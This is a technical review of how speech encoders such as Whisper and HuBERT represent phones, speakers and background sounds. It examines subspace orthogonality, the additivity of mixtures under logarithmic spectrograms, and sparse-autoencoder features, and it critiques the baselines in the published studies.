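
The 0.13 figure is barely above chance. Liu and colleagues report the cosine between each speaker direction and the closest of 39 phone directions in CPC-big, which has 512 dimensions. For random directions, that closest match would average about 0.11. The average absolute cosine between random directions in 768 dimensions, about 0.03, is too low a baseline because it assumes more dimensions and doesn't select the closest match. At least one speaker direction does overlap with a phone direction more than chance would produce, since the maximum is 0.26 and the largest cosine among all 780 random pairs would be around 0.15.

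CRV has a similar floor. Removing 39 random directions from a 768-dimensional space removes about 5% of the phone variance on average, so two unrelated subspaces would score about 0.95 without any training to separate them. A score near 1 is therefore weak evidence that the encoder learned to separate the two properties, although perpendicular directions are useful to a later layer however they arose.

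These baselines assume that an encoder uses all its dimensions equally, which real encoders don't. Mohamed and colleagues measured evenness with IsoScore, which roughly estimates the share of dimensions in equal use, and found values between nearly 0 and 0.18. Even the top value would give CPC-big only about 92 effective dimensions. The closest match among random directions in 92 dimensions would be about 0.25, so 0.13 would be clearly lower than chance. This calculation is rough because IsoScore describes individual frames, while the directions come from averages. Still, it shows that 0.13 may be lower than chance, and somebody would need to measure a better baseline on the same vectors to find out.

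An untrained copy of the same network is a better comparison, because it shares the architecture and receives the same audio. In an untrained CPC-big, the first two speaker and phone directions were very strongly aligned, and the phone subspace overlapped with the speaker subspace more than it did in a plain log-mel spectrogram. Training clearly reduced the overlap in this model. But an untrained HuBERT already scored fairly high on orthogonality in its final layers, though lower than the trained versions, so part of HuBERT's orthogonality may come from its architecture, perhaps because its later layers combine information over longer stretches of audio.

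### What the subspaces contain

Subspaces can share information even when they are perpendicular. *Representation Purification for End-to-End Speech Translation* (2024), which trains a model to project unwanted content out of speech vectors, makes this point about its own method. For example, if two perpendicular coordinates rise and fall together, you can predict one from the other.

Naowarat and colleagues applied their four measurements to layer 11 of HuBERT to test directly what a phone subspace contains about speakers and what a speaker subspace contains about phones. They estimated the subspaces from 40 speakers, then trained and tested the probes on 40 others. Probes on the full vector had 79.9% speaker accuracy and a 12.2% phone error rate, compared with 2.7% and 92.2% for always choosing the most common label.

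| Source of the speaker directions | Speaker accuracy inside the subspace (retention) | Speaker accuracy outside it (leakage) | Phone error inside it (purity) | Phone error outside it (interference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 7.5% | 77.4% | 42.3% | 12.4% |
| PCA of speaker averages | 18.1% | 54.3% | 38.7% | 12.5% |
| LEACE | 48.9% | 54.4% | 88.3% | 12.5% |

Interference is equally low in all three rows. Removing the speaker directions hardly affects the phones, but neither does removing the same number of random directions. That Liu and colleagues' phone probe still worked after 40 of 512 directions were removed is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears. Their improved distances between phones are more persuasive, because there is no obvious reason why random deletion would make phones easier to tell apart.

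Testing how well a probe can identify phones from the speaker subspace is more informative than measuring overlap. A probe can identify 61% of phones from the speaker subspace found with PCA, the method used in the cosine and CRV studies, which is slightly more than it can from a random subspace. HuBERT spreads phone information so widely that nearly any 40 directions contain a good deal of it, so a speaker subspace can be full of phonetic information even if its overlap with the phone subspace is no more than chance. LEACE, which corrects for how the dimensions vary together, found a speaker subspace in which phones are almost unreadable. HuBERT therefore does have directions that carry speaker identity and little phone information, but the PCA method doesn't isolate them.

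Phone information was easier to confine to a subspace. A probe identified 82.6% of phones from the LEACE phone subspace, close to the 87.8% from the full vector in that experiment, and 29.6% from what lay outside the subspace. The subspace contained almost no information about the speaker, and removing it raised the speaker error only from 20.1% to 21.2%.

No such compact subspace held speaker identity. Naowarat and colleagues suspected that directions estimated from 40 people fit those people too closely, so they estimated new ones from 1,172 speakers and varied how many they removed:

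| Speaker directions removed, of 768 | Speaker accuracy afterwards | Phone error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 39.7% | 12.4% |
| 100 | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| 300 | 11.3% | 14.0% |
| 500 | 6.9% | 17.1% |
| 700 | 3.7% | 36.6% |

Removing nearly all the speaker information tripled the phone error. Naowarat and colleagues conclude that linear speaker information cannot be fully removed without affecting phone recognition. The last row may overstate the overlap, though, because much of the increase in error could come from having so few directions left. Removing 700 directions leaves only 68, and 40 random directions give a phone error of 42.3%.

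### From speakers to passing cars

A speaker's vocal tract shapes every phone, so speaker identity is a property of the speech signal itself. A passing car is a second source that adds its own energy, varies in loudness and can hide a consonant completely. Unlike the speaker, it is absent from most speech frames. Encoders trained on audiobooks have also been exposed to far more variation in speaker than in background sound. The phone and speaker studies mostly left background sound out of their analysis. Liu and colleagues ignored frames labelled as silence or "spoken noise", and Gubian and colleagues excluded non-speech sounds.

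If independence produces perpendicular directions, a randomly chosen noise should separate well from phones, because the noise doesn't depend on what anybody says. But the noise and speech must be independent in the encoder's training audio, which must also contain enough background sound to learn from. Whisper's web audio probably provides more background sound than HuBERT's audiobooks, but music is linked to particular kinds of programme, which makes background sound less independent of speech.

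Speaker identity also stays constant throughout a recording. When Liu and colleagues subtracted each speaker's average vector, the speaker probe's error rose to 76%, almost as high as after deleting the speaker directions. Most of what the probe used was therefore a constant offset. A refrigerator's hum might produce a similar offset, but the sound of a car that passes in three seconds would be harder to remove by subtracting an average.

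With background speech, the encoder would also have to mark which talker produced each phone. Encoders already do something similar for neighbouring phones. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) reports that a frame's vector carries information about the previous and next phones as well as the current one, and that properties such as voicing have a different direction for each position, with these directions roughly perpendicular to each other. An encoder could conceivably separate two talkers in the same way, with one set of phone directions for each. But telling the foreground talker from the background talker is harder than telling neighbouring phones apart by their order in time.

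No published study seems to have measured the overlap between phone and background-sound subspaces in a speech encoder. The closest measurement comes from audio-text models, which place whole sound clips and written descriptions in a shared space. In *Prototype-Rectified Iterative Self-supervised Manifold Denoising under Severe Acoustic Shift*, Shukla, Thakur and colleagues (2026) subtracted the vector of each clean clip from that of its noisy version, using noise from four environments. More than 90% of the energy in these differences lay in the leading 60 components. They take this to mean that noise leaves the directions that identify the foreground sound mostly unchanged.

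A small number of components does not show that the foreground survives. Suppose the noise were so loud that every noisy clip ended up at the same point $c$. The difference for a clip with clean vector $e$ would be $c - e$, which varies in the same directions as the clean vectors. If the clean clips come from a limited set of sound classes, they may vary along relatively few directions, and the differences would look just as concentrated even though the foreground was gone. Showing that the foreground survives requires comparing the noise directions with the directions that distinguish the foreground sounds.

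Shukla and colleagues found such an overlap when they projected out directions they had identified as noise. The vectors for broadband sounds, whose energy is spread over many frequencies, lay partly along those directions, so the projection damaged them. A correction recovered up to 8.16 percentage points of accuracy for the worst-affected class. If speech encoders behave similarly, removing broadband noise would be more likely to damage hissing consonants such as "s" than vowels. This remains a guess, because vectors for whole clips provide little information about individual phones.

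Some work on speech recognition assumes a division into subspaces. In *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR*, Xie, Song and colleagues (2026) study recognisers that pass an encoder's output to a large language model. They describe the encoder's space as a combination of a linguistic subspace for phones and words, a paralinguistic one for the speaker's prosody and emotion, and a non-linguistic one for environmental noise. They call this "a useful abstraction" and say the subspaces are not strictly orthogonal. Their experiments measure how concentrated the vectors are and how much phonetic and semantic information a linear method can recover, but not where the noise lies. Other researchers impose a split by training extra modules, as Gopal and colleagues did on Whisper's output, but such a module may not reflect how the original encoder arranges speech and noise.

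The phone and speaker comparisons don't include Whisper, though it has suitable properties to compare. In Whisper-large-v3, Glazer and colleagues found that a linear probe's accuracy for the speaker's gender rose from 55.5% at layer 0 to 94.6% at layer 25. Their "noisy" label was easiest to read at layer 27. Gender and noise are thus easy to read in the same part of the network, but the probes' accuracy doesn't show whether the directions that encode them overlap.

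A direct test could mix every speech recording with many different sounds at fixed signal-to-noise ratios, then average the vectors by phone and by sound. It would need to use only frames in which the sound is active, because averages over whole recordings would favor continuous sounds such as hums over intermittent ones such as barks. Across 20 sounds, *Quieter Than the Room* found a correlation of 0.85 between the share of time a sound was active and how quiet it could be while still shifting the representation as much as a repeat take. The test would also need sounds not used to estimate the subspace. Naowarat and colleagues expect compact subspaces to generalise poorly for properties with unlimited variety, and background sounds, like speakers, can vary without limit.

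Even this experiment would have a blind spot, because averaging can hide the way a sound changes particular phones. Write the average vector for phone $p$ in the presence of sound $n$ as

$$h_{pn} = m + a_p + b_n + c_{pn},$$

where $m$ is the overall average, $a_p$ is the typical effect of the phone, $b_n$ is the typical effect of the sound, and $c_{pn}$ is whatever is specific to the combination. If every phone occurs equally often with every sound, averaging over sounds leaves only $m + a_p$, and averaging over phones leaves only $m + b_n$. The specific part cancels out of both. The phone and sound subspaces could then be exactly perpendicular while a drill turned the vector for "t" into something close to the vector for "k". Detecting that requires comparing each mixture with its own speech and its own sound, which is a test of additivity.

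## Is a mixture represented as the sum of its sounds?

An encoder is additive if a mixture shifts its vector from the vector for silence by the sum of the shifts that the speech and the background each cause alone. Someone who knew the background's shift could then subtract it from the mixture's vector to recover the vector for clean speech, or subtract the speech's shift to recover the vector for the background. Directions learned from isolated sounds would also describe those sounds in mixtures, which they may not do if the encoder isn't additive.

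### What the logarithm does to a sum

The logarithm in Whisper's spectrogram breaks additivity before the first layer. Suppose that in one cell of the spectrogram (one frequency band in one time window), silence has power 1, the noise has power 10 and the speech has power 100. Their base-10 logarithms are 0, 1 and 2, so an additive code would give the mixture a value of 1 + 2 = 3. But the mixture's power is about 110, and the logarithm of 110 is 2.04, so the louder sound almost entirely determines the value.

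Roweis, in *Factorial Models and Refiltering for Speech Separation and Denoising*, credits Roger Moore with noticing in 1983 that the log spectrogram of a mixture is nearly equal, in each cell, to the larger of the two sounds' values. The error is largest when the two powers are equal, where the mixture exceeds the maximum by only 0.30 on a log10 scale. Two independent talkers are rarely both loud and nearly equal in the same cell, because speech has substantial energy in any narrow band only a small fraction of the time.

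These figures leave out phase. Waves of the same frequency can reinforce or cancel each other, which adds a third term to the power. In the notation of Hershey, Rennie and Le Roux (2012), in *Factorial Models for Noise Robust Speech Recognition*, but ignoring the effect of the recording channel,

$$|Y|^2 = |X|^2 + |N|^2 + 2|X||N|\cos\varphi,$$

where $X$, $N$ and $Y$ are the speech, noise and mixture at one frequency and $\varphi$ is the phase difference. With powers of 100 and 10, the mixture's power can fall anywhere from 47 to 173, and its logarithm from 1.67 to 2.24. If all phase differences are equally likely, the average logarithm is exactly 2, the larger of the two original values.

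Logarithms are still useful for speech recognition because the vocal tract shapes a phone by multiplying the power at each frequency, and the logarithm turns that multiplication into a sum. Hershey and colleagues describe a dilemma in which phonetic content is hard to isolate on scales where noise is additive, while noise is hard to remove on the scales that suit phones.

On a logarithmic scale, subtracting the noise can distort the speech more than leaving it in. If the speech has a power of 100 and the noise has a power of 10, their base-10 logarithms are 2 and 1, and the mixture's is 2.04. Subtracting 1 from 2.04 leaves 1.04, which corresponds to a power of about 11, whereas the untouched mixture's power of 110 is much closer to the clean speech. A code can therefore fail a test of additivity because it preserves the louder sound, so failure alone doesn't show that the speech has been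 degraded.

When the background is louder, changes in the speech affect the cell much less. With noise at power 1,000, raising the speech from 10 to 100 moves the cell only from 3.004 to 3.041, compared with a full unit without noise. Ordinary fluctuations in the noise easily hide such a small change, so most of the speech information in that cell is lost before the encoder's first layer. The encoder can still infer the missing speech from other cells because, as Roweis points out, speech is redundant across frequency bands. HuBERT's waveform input avoids the logarithm but not the masking, since each sample of a mixture is one number that countless pairs of speech and noise values could produce.

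Some speech enhancers use this pattern. *Speech Enhancement using a Deep Mixture of Experts* (2017) trains networks to mark the cells in which speech is louder than noise. *Speech Separation Using Gain-Adapted Factorial Hidden Markov Models* (2019) applies the same maximum rule to two talkers and also accounts for their volume. Turning one talker up adds a constant to that talker's log spectrum, but the mixture changes appreciably only in cells where that talker is already louder or becomes louder than the other. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore affects which sound determines the mixture's level in each cell.

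### The same sounds added to two scenes

The encoder's layers could in principle undo some of the logarithm's effect, so that a mixture's vector is the sum of its sounds' vectors. In *Evaluating Compositional Structure in Audio Representations*, Chen, Steers and colleagues (2026) tested Whisper and six other encoders for this kind of structure, using synthesised tones instead of speech. Each ten-second scene contained one to four sources, and each source had one of eight timbres, eight pitches, eight repetition rates and eight volumes. They averaged each encoder's vectors over the scene, leaving out the padding for Whisper.

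Their first task, A-COAT, starts from two scenes, $A$ and $C$, and adds the same one to three sources to both, giving $B$ and $D$. With $z$ for the averaged vector, the score is the cosine between the two changes:

$$\text{A-COAT} = \cos\left(z_B - z_A,\; z_D - z_C\right).$$

An additive encoder scores 1 because the new sources have the same effect in both scenes. Taking differences also cancels any constant that all vectors share. The score is the average over 2,000 such sets of four scenes.

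The second task, A-TRE, tests whether a list of a scene's sources and their properties is enough to predict the scene's vector. A small model learns one vector for each timbre, pitch, rate and volume, and represents each source as the sum of its four vectors. A single transformer layer then combines these sums into a predicted vector for the scene. The score is the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors on 1,000 new scenes.

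| Encoder or baseline | Training | A-COAT | A-TRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downsampled waveform | none | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| AudioMAE | rebuild hidden parts of a spectrogram | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| BEATs | predict labels for hidden parts | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| CLAP | match audio to written descriptions | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| Whisper large-v2 | transcribe speech | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| AF-Whisper | adapt Whisper for questions about audio | 0.28 | 0.89 |
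| PANNs | classify sounds | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| PaSST | classify sounds | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Random vectors | none | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Whisper's cosine of 0.32 is far from additive. One way to interpret this is to split each change into a part common to both scenes and a part specific to one. If the specific parts are unrelated and of similar size, a cosine of 0.32 means the common part makes up about a third of each change's squared length. Scores varied widely between sets of scenes, with a standard deviation of 0.22 for Whisper, and tended to fall as the sources became more diverse.

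Even the common third may not identify the added sounds, because adding any tone could move the vector in the same general "more sound" direction. The random baseline can't rule this out, since it replaces the encoder's output with unrelated numbers. A better control would add different sources to $A$ and $C$ and check how much the cosine drops. A log-mel spectrogram baseline would also help, because a tone that stands out in a quiet scene can be masked by louder ones in another. Without it, we can't tell how much of Whisper's shortfall comes from the encoder and how much from its input.

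The cosine also ignores how large each change is. If adding a tone moved the vector five units in one scene and one unit in the same direction in the other, A-COAT would be 1, but subtracting the first change from the second mixture's vector would remove five times what the tone had added.

Whisper's 0.98 on A-TRE is consistent with its low A-COAT score. The transformer layer in A-TRE can combine sources in non-additive ways, so the task measures whether a scene's vector is predictable, even if it isn't a sum. High cosines can also come from a component common to all the vectors. Chen and colleagues don't report a baseline that always predicts the average vector, which would show how much of the 0.98 comes from that shared component.

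### Predicting combinations in real recordings

Xue, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio Representations Compose Additively?*, used real recordings with labels for the sounds in them. They grouped clips with exactly the same set of labels and averaged each group's vectors. These averages form the rows of a matrix $R$. A second matrix, $S$, has the same rows and one column per type of sound, with a 1 where the label is present and a 0 where it isn't. Additivity then means that one can find a matrix $W$, with one vector for each type of sound, such that

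$$SW \approx R.$$

For a group labelled "speech" and "dog", the prediction is the speech vector plus the dog vector. This prediction is tested on combinations left out when fitting $W$, so the vectors for speech and dogs must come from other groups, such as speech with music or a dog with traffic.

Xue and colleagues tested two speech encoders, HuBERT-large and wav2vec 2.0 base, in versions fine-tuned for transcription, and averaged the last layer's vectors over each clip. Their third model, CLAP, was trained on many kinds of sound paired with text. They did not test Whisper.

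They first checked for a linear relation between labels and vectors using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of labels and of vector coordinates that correlate most strongly. The correlations were higher than with shuffled labels for all three models and both datasets. Next, they left out one combination of labels at a time and tested predictions for it. On FSD50K, a collection of everyday sounds with 200 labels, they tested 39,680 clips in 1,289 combinations. All three models scored better than the best of 100 shuffles on all five measures, but for HuBERT the average cosine between prediction and truth was only 0.968, compared with 0.957 after shuffling. For CLAP, it was 0.686, compared with 0.270 after shuffling.

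A harder test held out about 20% of the combinations at once and was repeated over 20 random splits. It added a baseline that, instead of using sums, either copies the vector of the training combination with the most similar labels or averages training vectors weighted by label overlap. The table gives the FSD50K results. Relative error is the size of the prediction error divided by the size of the true vectors, and retrieval is how often the true vector was among the five held-out vectors closest to the prediction.

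| Encoder | Measure | Sum of sounds | Shuffled labels | Similar labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | relative error | 0.78 | 1.03 | 0.81 |
| CLAP | retrieval | 57% | 4% | 52% |
| HuBERT | relative error | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| HuBERT | retrieval | 8% | 4% | 14% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | relative error | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | retrieval | 7% | 4% | 11% |

Xue and colleagues conclude that the evidence for additivity is strong for CLAP and partial for the two speech models. "Strong" seems generous. CLAP did win on every measure, but its sums were off by 78% of the vectors' size and only slightly better than copying the vector of a similar combination. For HuBERT, copying worked much better than adding up sounds.

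Part of HuBERT's poor result may come from how Xue and colleagues fitted the sums. HuBERT's averages all point in nearly the same direction, which is why even shuffled labels give a cosine of about 0.96. This suggests that all clips share a large constant vector. The FSD50K fit had no separate term for such a constant, so it had to be included in the vectors for individual sounds. The sum for a group with three labels could then contain three times as much of it as the sum for a group with one, although each group's true vector contains it only once. Copying another group's vector avoids this problem because that vector also contains the constant only once.

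On the other dataset, CHiME-Home, the fit did subtract the averages first. HuBERT's relative error was 0.13 for sums, 0.13 for shuffled labels and 0.14 for similar labels. Copying no longer had an advantage, but the sums still did no better than shuffled labels. This is a weak test because CHiME-Home has only seven types of sound and 66 usable combinations.

The choice of layer also limits what the result shows. In earlier probes of HuBERT, background sounds became harder to decode in the deeper layers, and fine-tuning for transcription makes the last layer even less likely to keep them. HuBERT may fail here partly because little background information remains in that layer to be added, so an earlier layer could behave differently.

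Many of the combinations may not be mixtures. FSD50K's labels form a hierarchy, so a recording of one bird can carry the labels "bird", "wild animal" and "animal". Predicting its vector from those three labels tests whether the encoder arranges categories neatly, but the recording has no second sound that could interfere with the first.

### An autoencoder trained to add

Training can encourage additivity, even if it rarely appears on its own. In *Learning Linearity in Audio Consistency Autoencoders via Implicit Regularization*, Torres, Moussallam and Meseguer-Brocal (2025) did this for an autoencoder, a network that compresses audio into vectors and reconstructs the audio from them. They averaged the vectors of two clips and trained the decoder to produce the average of the two waveforms. They also multiplied vectors by random amounts and trained it to produce audio that was louder or quieter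 by the same factor. They did not change the network's design or loss function.

They tested additivity on songs with separate recordings of the vocals, bass, drums and other instruments. For the four parts $s_i$ and an encoder $\mathrm{Enc}$, the error is

$$\frac{\lVert \mathrm{Enc}(\sum_i s_i) - \sum_i \mathrm{Enc}(s_i) \rVert_2}{\lVert \mathrm{Enc}(\sum_i s_i) \rVert_2}.$$

The score measures how far the sum of the individual sounds' vectors is from the mixture's vector. A perfect sum scores 0, and a vector of zeros in place of the sum scores 1. The autoencoder with additive training scored 0.60. A version of the same network without that training scored 2.73, the public version of that network 2.82, and Stable Audio's autoencoder 1.71. For these three networks without additive training, the sum predicted the mixture's vector worse than a vector of zeros did.

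The constant in the encoded vectors that inflates HuBERT's errors could also cause much of the untrained networks' error, even if the rest of their vectors added reasonably well. The formula subtracts the sum of four encoded parts from one encoded mixture without correcting for silence, so an encoder that gave every recording the same vector would score exactly 3.

The same concern applies to an earlier plot of non-additivity in *Operational Latent Spaces* (Hawley and Tackett, 2024). The paper used CLAP and a sound classifier called VGGish to plot the vectors of separate musical parts, the sums of those vectors, and the vectors of the full mixes. The parts were close together, and the sums were far from the mixes. If four parts all lie near some point $p$, their sum lies near $4p$, so the plot doesn't show whether the smaller differences between the parts add up.

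Comparing the two versions of Torres and colleagues' own network is more informative. The version that scored 2.73 was trained on the same artificial mixtures and volume changes as the other, but its decoder was never given averaged or rescaled vectors. Training on mixtures was therefore not enough to make the vectors additive. Whisper's training data includes plenty of speech over music, but its transcription training doesn't require the vector for a mixture to equal the sum of the vectors for the speech and the music.

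Additive training also improved subtraction, without noticeably harming reconstruction. When Torres and colleagues subtracted the accompaniment's vectors from those of the full song and decoded the result, they got vocals with a signal-to-distortion ratio of −1.2 dB, compared with −12.6 dB without additive training. This method needs a separate recording of the accompaniment, so it is a test of the code rather than a practical way to isolate a singer. Even after additive training, the sum of the sources' vectors differed from the mixture's vector by 60% of the latter's size.

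The autoencoder's input is also non-additive, because the amplitude at each frequency is compressed by raising it to the power 0.65. So a non-additive input doesn't prevent a network from learning vectors that are closer to additive. But Whisper's logarithm compresses amplitudes more strongly, and the autoencoder's decoder has to reproduce all the audio, so it needs information that a transcription model can drop.

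Some audio codecs are designed to represent a mixture as the sum of its sounds. *SUNAC* (2025) describes an earlier codec, SDCodec, that reconstructs a mixture by decoding the sum of its features for speech, music and sound effects. Because the architecture imposes this additivity, it provides no evidence about whether encoders designed without that constraint are also additive.

### Why averages aren't enough

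Chen et al. and Xue et al. averaged vectors over whole clips. A clip average can look additive even when individual frames do not, because errors in different frames can cancel, just as effects specific to one phone cancel in averages over phones. This matters for transcription, which needs the right information in the right frames.

A stranger case follows from the maximum rule. Imagine an encoder that keeps only the louder sound in each frame. In a clip of 100 frames, the speech is louder in 60 and the background in 40, so the clip average is

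$$\bar h = 0.6\,\bar h_{\text{speech}} + 0.4\,\bar h_{\text{background}},$$

where each average on the right covers only the frames in which that sound won. This is a weighted sum, and a fit over many similar clips could find stable vectors for speech and background. Yet the encoder has no speech information in 40 of the frames.

Sounds that occur one after another create the same impression without any masking. A clip labelled "speech" and "dog" might contain a sentence followed by a bark. Its average would combine speech frames and bark frames even if the encoder could not represent the two together. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that they treat a clip as an unordered set of sounds and don't model timing. CLAP still scored higher than shuffled labels on clips of at most 4.5 seconds, with a cosine of 0.68 against 0.28, but a bark can also follow a sentence within that time.

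In *CodecSep*, Banerjee and Arora (2025) compare a mixture with its parts frame by frame, though they use an audio codec and not a speech recogniser. They encoded one mixture of speech, music and sound effects, encoded each part separately, and subtracted the average of the parts' vectors from the mixture's vectors at every frame and coordinate. The difference was small over broad regions. They decline to call this evidence of additivity, partly because the dataset adjusts the loudness of the parts during mixing, so the mixture isn't a simple average of the waveforms. A single example also can't show how the difference changes with loudness or type of sound.

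For a speech encoder, the comparison with silence from the start of this inquiry gives a suitable frame-by-frame measure. Dividing the remainder by the speech's own contribution makes it easier to interpret:

$$\epsilon_t = \frac{\lVert h_t(s+\alpha n) - h_t(s) - h_t(\alpha n) + h_t(0)\rVert}{\lVert h_t(s) - h_t(0)\rVert}.$$

Here $t$ is the frame, and $\alpha$ sets the loudness of the background. The spectrogram cell from the first example gives a ratio of 0.96/2 = 0.48 before any encoder layer processes it. Computing the same ratio for all of Whisper's input would show whether its layers make the representation more or less additive.

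This ratio should be read together with the distance between the mixture's vector and the clean speech vector in the same frame. If that distance is small but $\epsilon_t$ is large, the encoder has suppressed a background that it would have represented clearly if it had occurred alone. If the distance is large and $\epsilon_t$ is small, the background is present as a separate contribution that could be subtracted. If both are large, either masking or the encoder has changed the mixture's vector more than a sum can explain, and directions learned from isolated sounds are a poor guide to that frame. Published studies of Whisper and HuBERT don't seem to include these two measurements on controlled mixtures.

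## Do sparse autoencoders find separate features for speech and other sounds?

Probes and averaged directions can only find categories that a researcher has labeled. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite each vector as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary, don't need labels. If an encoder separates speech from other sounds, some features should respond only to speech and others only to sounds such as rain or keyboards. Researchers have found features of both kinds in Whisper and HuBERT, but nearly all by comparing separate recordings. A feature that responds to a siren playing alone may behave differently when somebody talks over the siren.

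### Phones, laughter and sirens

Sadov started with single neurons in a middle layer of Whisper's smallest model. One neuron had both its highest and its most negative values on the sound "m". It therefore didn't simply measure how much a sound resembles "m", since its most negative values should then have fallen on very different sounds. He then trained SAEs on the layer's output.

The first SAE had only 200 features. Some responded to a single phone, such as "m", and others to similar phones, such as "ch" and "sh". One responded to boundaries between words, even when there was no pause. Turning down a "th" feature removed "th" from several places in the transcript, so Whisper's decoder depends on what that feature represents. In the large model, Sadov found features for "s", for the word "you", and for the start of speech after silence. Another fired in gaps where a comma would go, and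 multiplying its strength by 100 filled the transcript with commas.

To look for background sounds, he trained another SAE on AudioSet and searched its features with ESC-50, the collection of short recordings in 50 sound classes. He lists eleven features:

| What the feature responded to | Features |
|---|---|
| One kind of sound | laughter; keyboard clacking; broadband noise, particularly outdoors |
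| Several kinds of sound | sirens with animal and infant cries; coughing with infant cries; coughing, laughter and sneezing; bells, buzzing and honking; bird and insect calls; animal bleating, human laughter and bird calls |
| Timing | silence before a sound; the pause after a repeated sound |

A siren and a crying baby both produce a sustained tone with a sliding pitch, so the feature they share may encode that pitch movement rather than the source of the sound. A drawn-out vowel also has a sliding pitch, so speech might activate the same feature. Searching ESC-50 couldn't show whether it does, because none of the dataset's 50 classes is speech. Laughter also appears in three of the eleven features, so the dictionary both merges different sounds and splits the same sound across features.

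These descriptions come from inspecting the recordings that activated each feature most strongly, so they don't show how often the laughter feature misses laughter or fires on something else. The dictionary learned from some real mixtures, since roughly half of AudioSet's clips contain speech, but Sadov didn't examine how its features behave in those clips.

HuBERT has phone-like features too. Parra (2025), in *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, trained an SAE with 4,096 features on the last layer of a large HuBERT model fine-tuned for transcription. The audio came from TIMIT, a collection of read sentences. When he clustered the SAE's outputs, a few clusters lined up clearly with silence, vowels or stops (consonants such as "t"). Among the features that varied most, four responded most strongly to affricates such as "ch", and three responded to every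 class of phone. Those three might track loudness or something else common to all speech. Testing whether they also respond to other sounds, such as traffic, would require a different dataset, because TIMIT contains only speech and silence.

### Sorting features by domain

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin and colleagues systematically compared speech with other audio. They trained a separate SAE with 6,144 features on each encoder layer of Whisper small and HuBERT base. Each SAE allows an average of 50 active features per frame across a batch, so some frames have more and others fewer. Each was trained on just under 2,800 hours of audio, about 40% speech, 45% music and 15% other sounds.

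They then assigned features to these three domains by how often each one fires. At the frame level, the activation frequency $f_{i,j}$ is the share of frames in domain $i$ in which feature $j$ is active. At the audio level, it is the share of recordings in which the feature fires at least once. A feature belongs to domain $i^*$ if its frequency there beats its frequency in every other domain $k$ by a fixed margin:

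$$f_{i^*,j} - f_{k,j} \ge \tau.$$

The margin $\tau$ is 0.3 or 0.5 for recordings, and 0.04, 0.1 or 0.2 for frames. Aparin and colleagues applied the rule to all three domains at once and then to each pair, so a feature can end up with two labels. Some invented features show how this works at the audio level, with a margin of 0.3:

| Invented feature | Fires in speech recordings | Fires in music | Fires in other sounds | Labels |
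|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel detector | 95% | 30% | 10% | speech |
| Non-speech texture | 10% | 60% | 55% | music and sounds |
| Siren detector | 0% | 0% | 2% | none |
| Sudden onset of any sound | 100% | 100% | 100% | none |

None of the three domains scores clearly highest on the second feature, but music and sounds both score much higher than speech.

In most layers of both models, the speech set was separate from the other two, while the music set contained nearly all of the sound set. Given how the rule works, this probably means that features favouring environmental sounds over speech usually favour music over speech too. The dictionaries therefore separate speech from non-speech much better than they separate music from environmental sounds.

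Aparin and colleagues also counted the features that belonged to just one domain. In Whisper, music accounted for roughly 20 to 28% at the audio level, peaking around layer 5. Speech peaked at about 13% in the middle layers, then fell to a few percent between layers 6 and 7, while its frame-level share rose from about 2% to 3.5%. The researchers suggest that some layers represent speech more locally, with features that respond to short events instead of marking whole recordings as speech.

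HuBERT had more speech features than Whisper at the audio level and fewer at the frame level. Features exclusive to environmental sounds were almost absent from HuBERT and rare in Whisper. In layers 6 and 7, Whisper's music features formed a group with average activation strengths of about 3 to 6, compared with 0.5 to 2 for its speech and sound features. HuBERT's speech, sound and music features had similar activation strengths.

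The larger number of music features doesn't show that Whisper devotes more of its representation to music than to speech. The SAEs were trained on more music than speech, and some features are close to duplicates. In Whisper's layer 4, 1,328 of the 6,144 features fired in largely the same music frames as another feature in the dictionary, compared with 755 for speech frames. Aparin and colleagues also point out that Whisper may represent speech more compactly and so need fewer features for it.

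### What the unassigned features imply

Whisper's lack of exclusive sound features seems to conflict with the siren and keyboard features that Sadov found. The assignment rule could explain much of the conflict. ESC-50 divides its recordings equally among 50 classes, so a perfect siren detector would fire in only 2% of them and could never reach the required margin of 30 percentage points. The rule can only find features that are common throughout a domain, and environmental sounds have little in common with each other.

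Speech has the same problem at the frame level. If "m" takes up 3% of speech frames, a feature that fires on every "m" and nothing else still misses even the lowest margin of 4 points. An average frame has 50 of the 6,144 features active, so the average feature fires in 0.8% of frames. At most 50/0.04 = 1,250 features, a fifth of the dictionary, could each fire in at least 4% of speech frames. The small frame-level shares are therefore weak evidence about how many speech features Whisper has.

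Many unassigned features are probably narrow detectors of this kind, which would fit an encoder that keeps sounds apart. But Aparin and colleagues also found broad features that fired in every recording from every domain. Such a feature might respond to a sudden onset or to high-frequency energy. In a mixture, an onset feature would respond to both a "t" and a slamming door, and we couldn't tell from its strength which of them caused it. Other features active in the same frame might distinguish the two sounds, but we can't determine this from the domain comparison. We could at least measure how common broad features are by splitting the unassigned features into those that fire rarely in every domain and those that fire often in every domain.

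Aparin and colleagues searched for single features that could detect a labelled sound with an F1 score above 0.5 (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected). They found laughter features in layers 1 to 6 of HuBERT and in layers 1, 6 and 9 of Whisper, as well as features for sighs and sneezes. They found no reliable feature for animal sounds or breathing, and concluded that the models encode these in a distributed way. For animals, the label may simply be too broad, since a feature for bird and insect calls, like the one in Sadov's list, would miss dogs and cows and so score badly on "animal sounds".

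They also ran the audio that activated each feature through a captioning model and had a language model summarise the captions. This produced labels such as "ringing alarms", "birds chirping" and "guitar playing", which weren't in the dataset's annotations. The method worked less well on speech. A feature that fires on the syllable "ba" was labelled "a man is speaking", because the captioning model was trained mostly on music and other sounds.

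The labeled domains overlap. FSD50K, one of the "sounds" datasets, contains both musical instruments and speech. The instruments make sound features more likely to look like music features. Aparin and colleagues removed clips with speech labels before a later steering experiment, but don't mention doing so here. Speech in the "sounds" domain should make it harder to find a separate set of speech features, so finding one anyway is fairly convincing.

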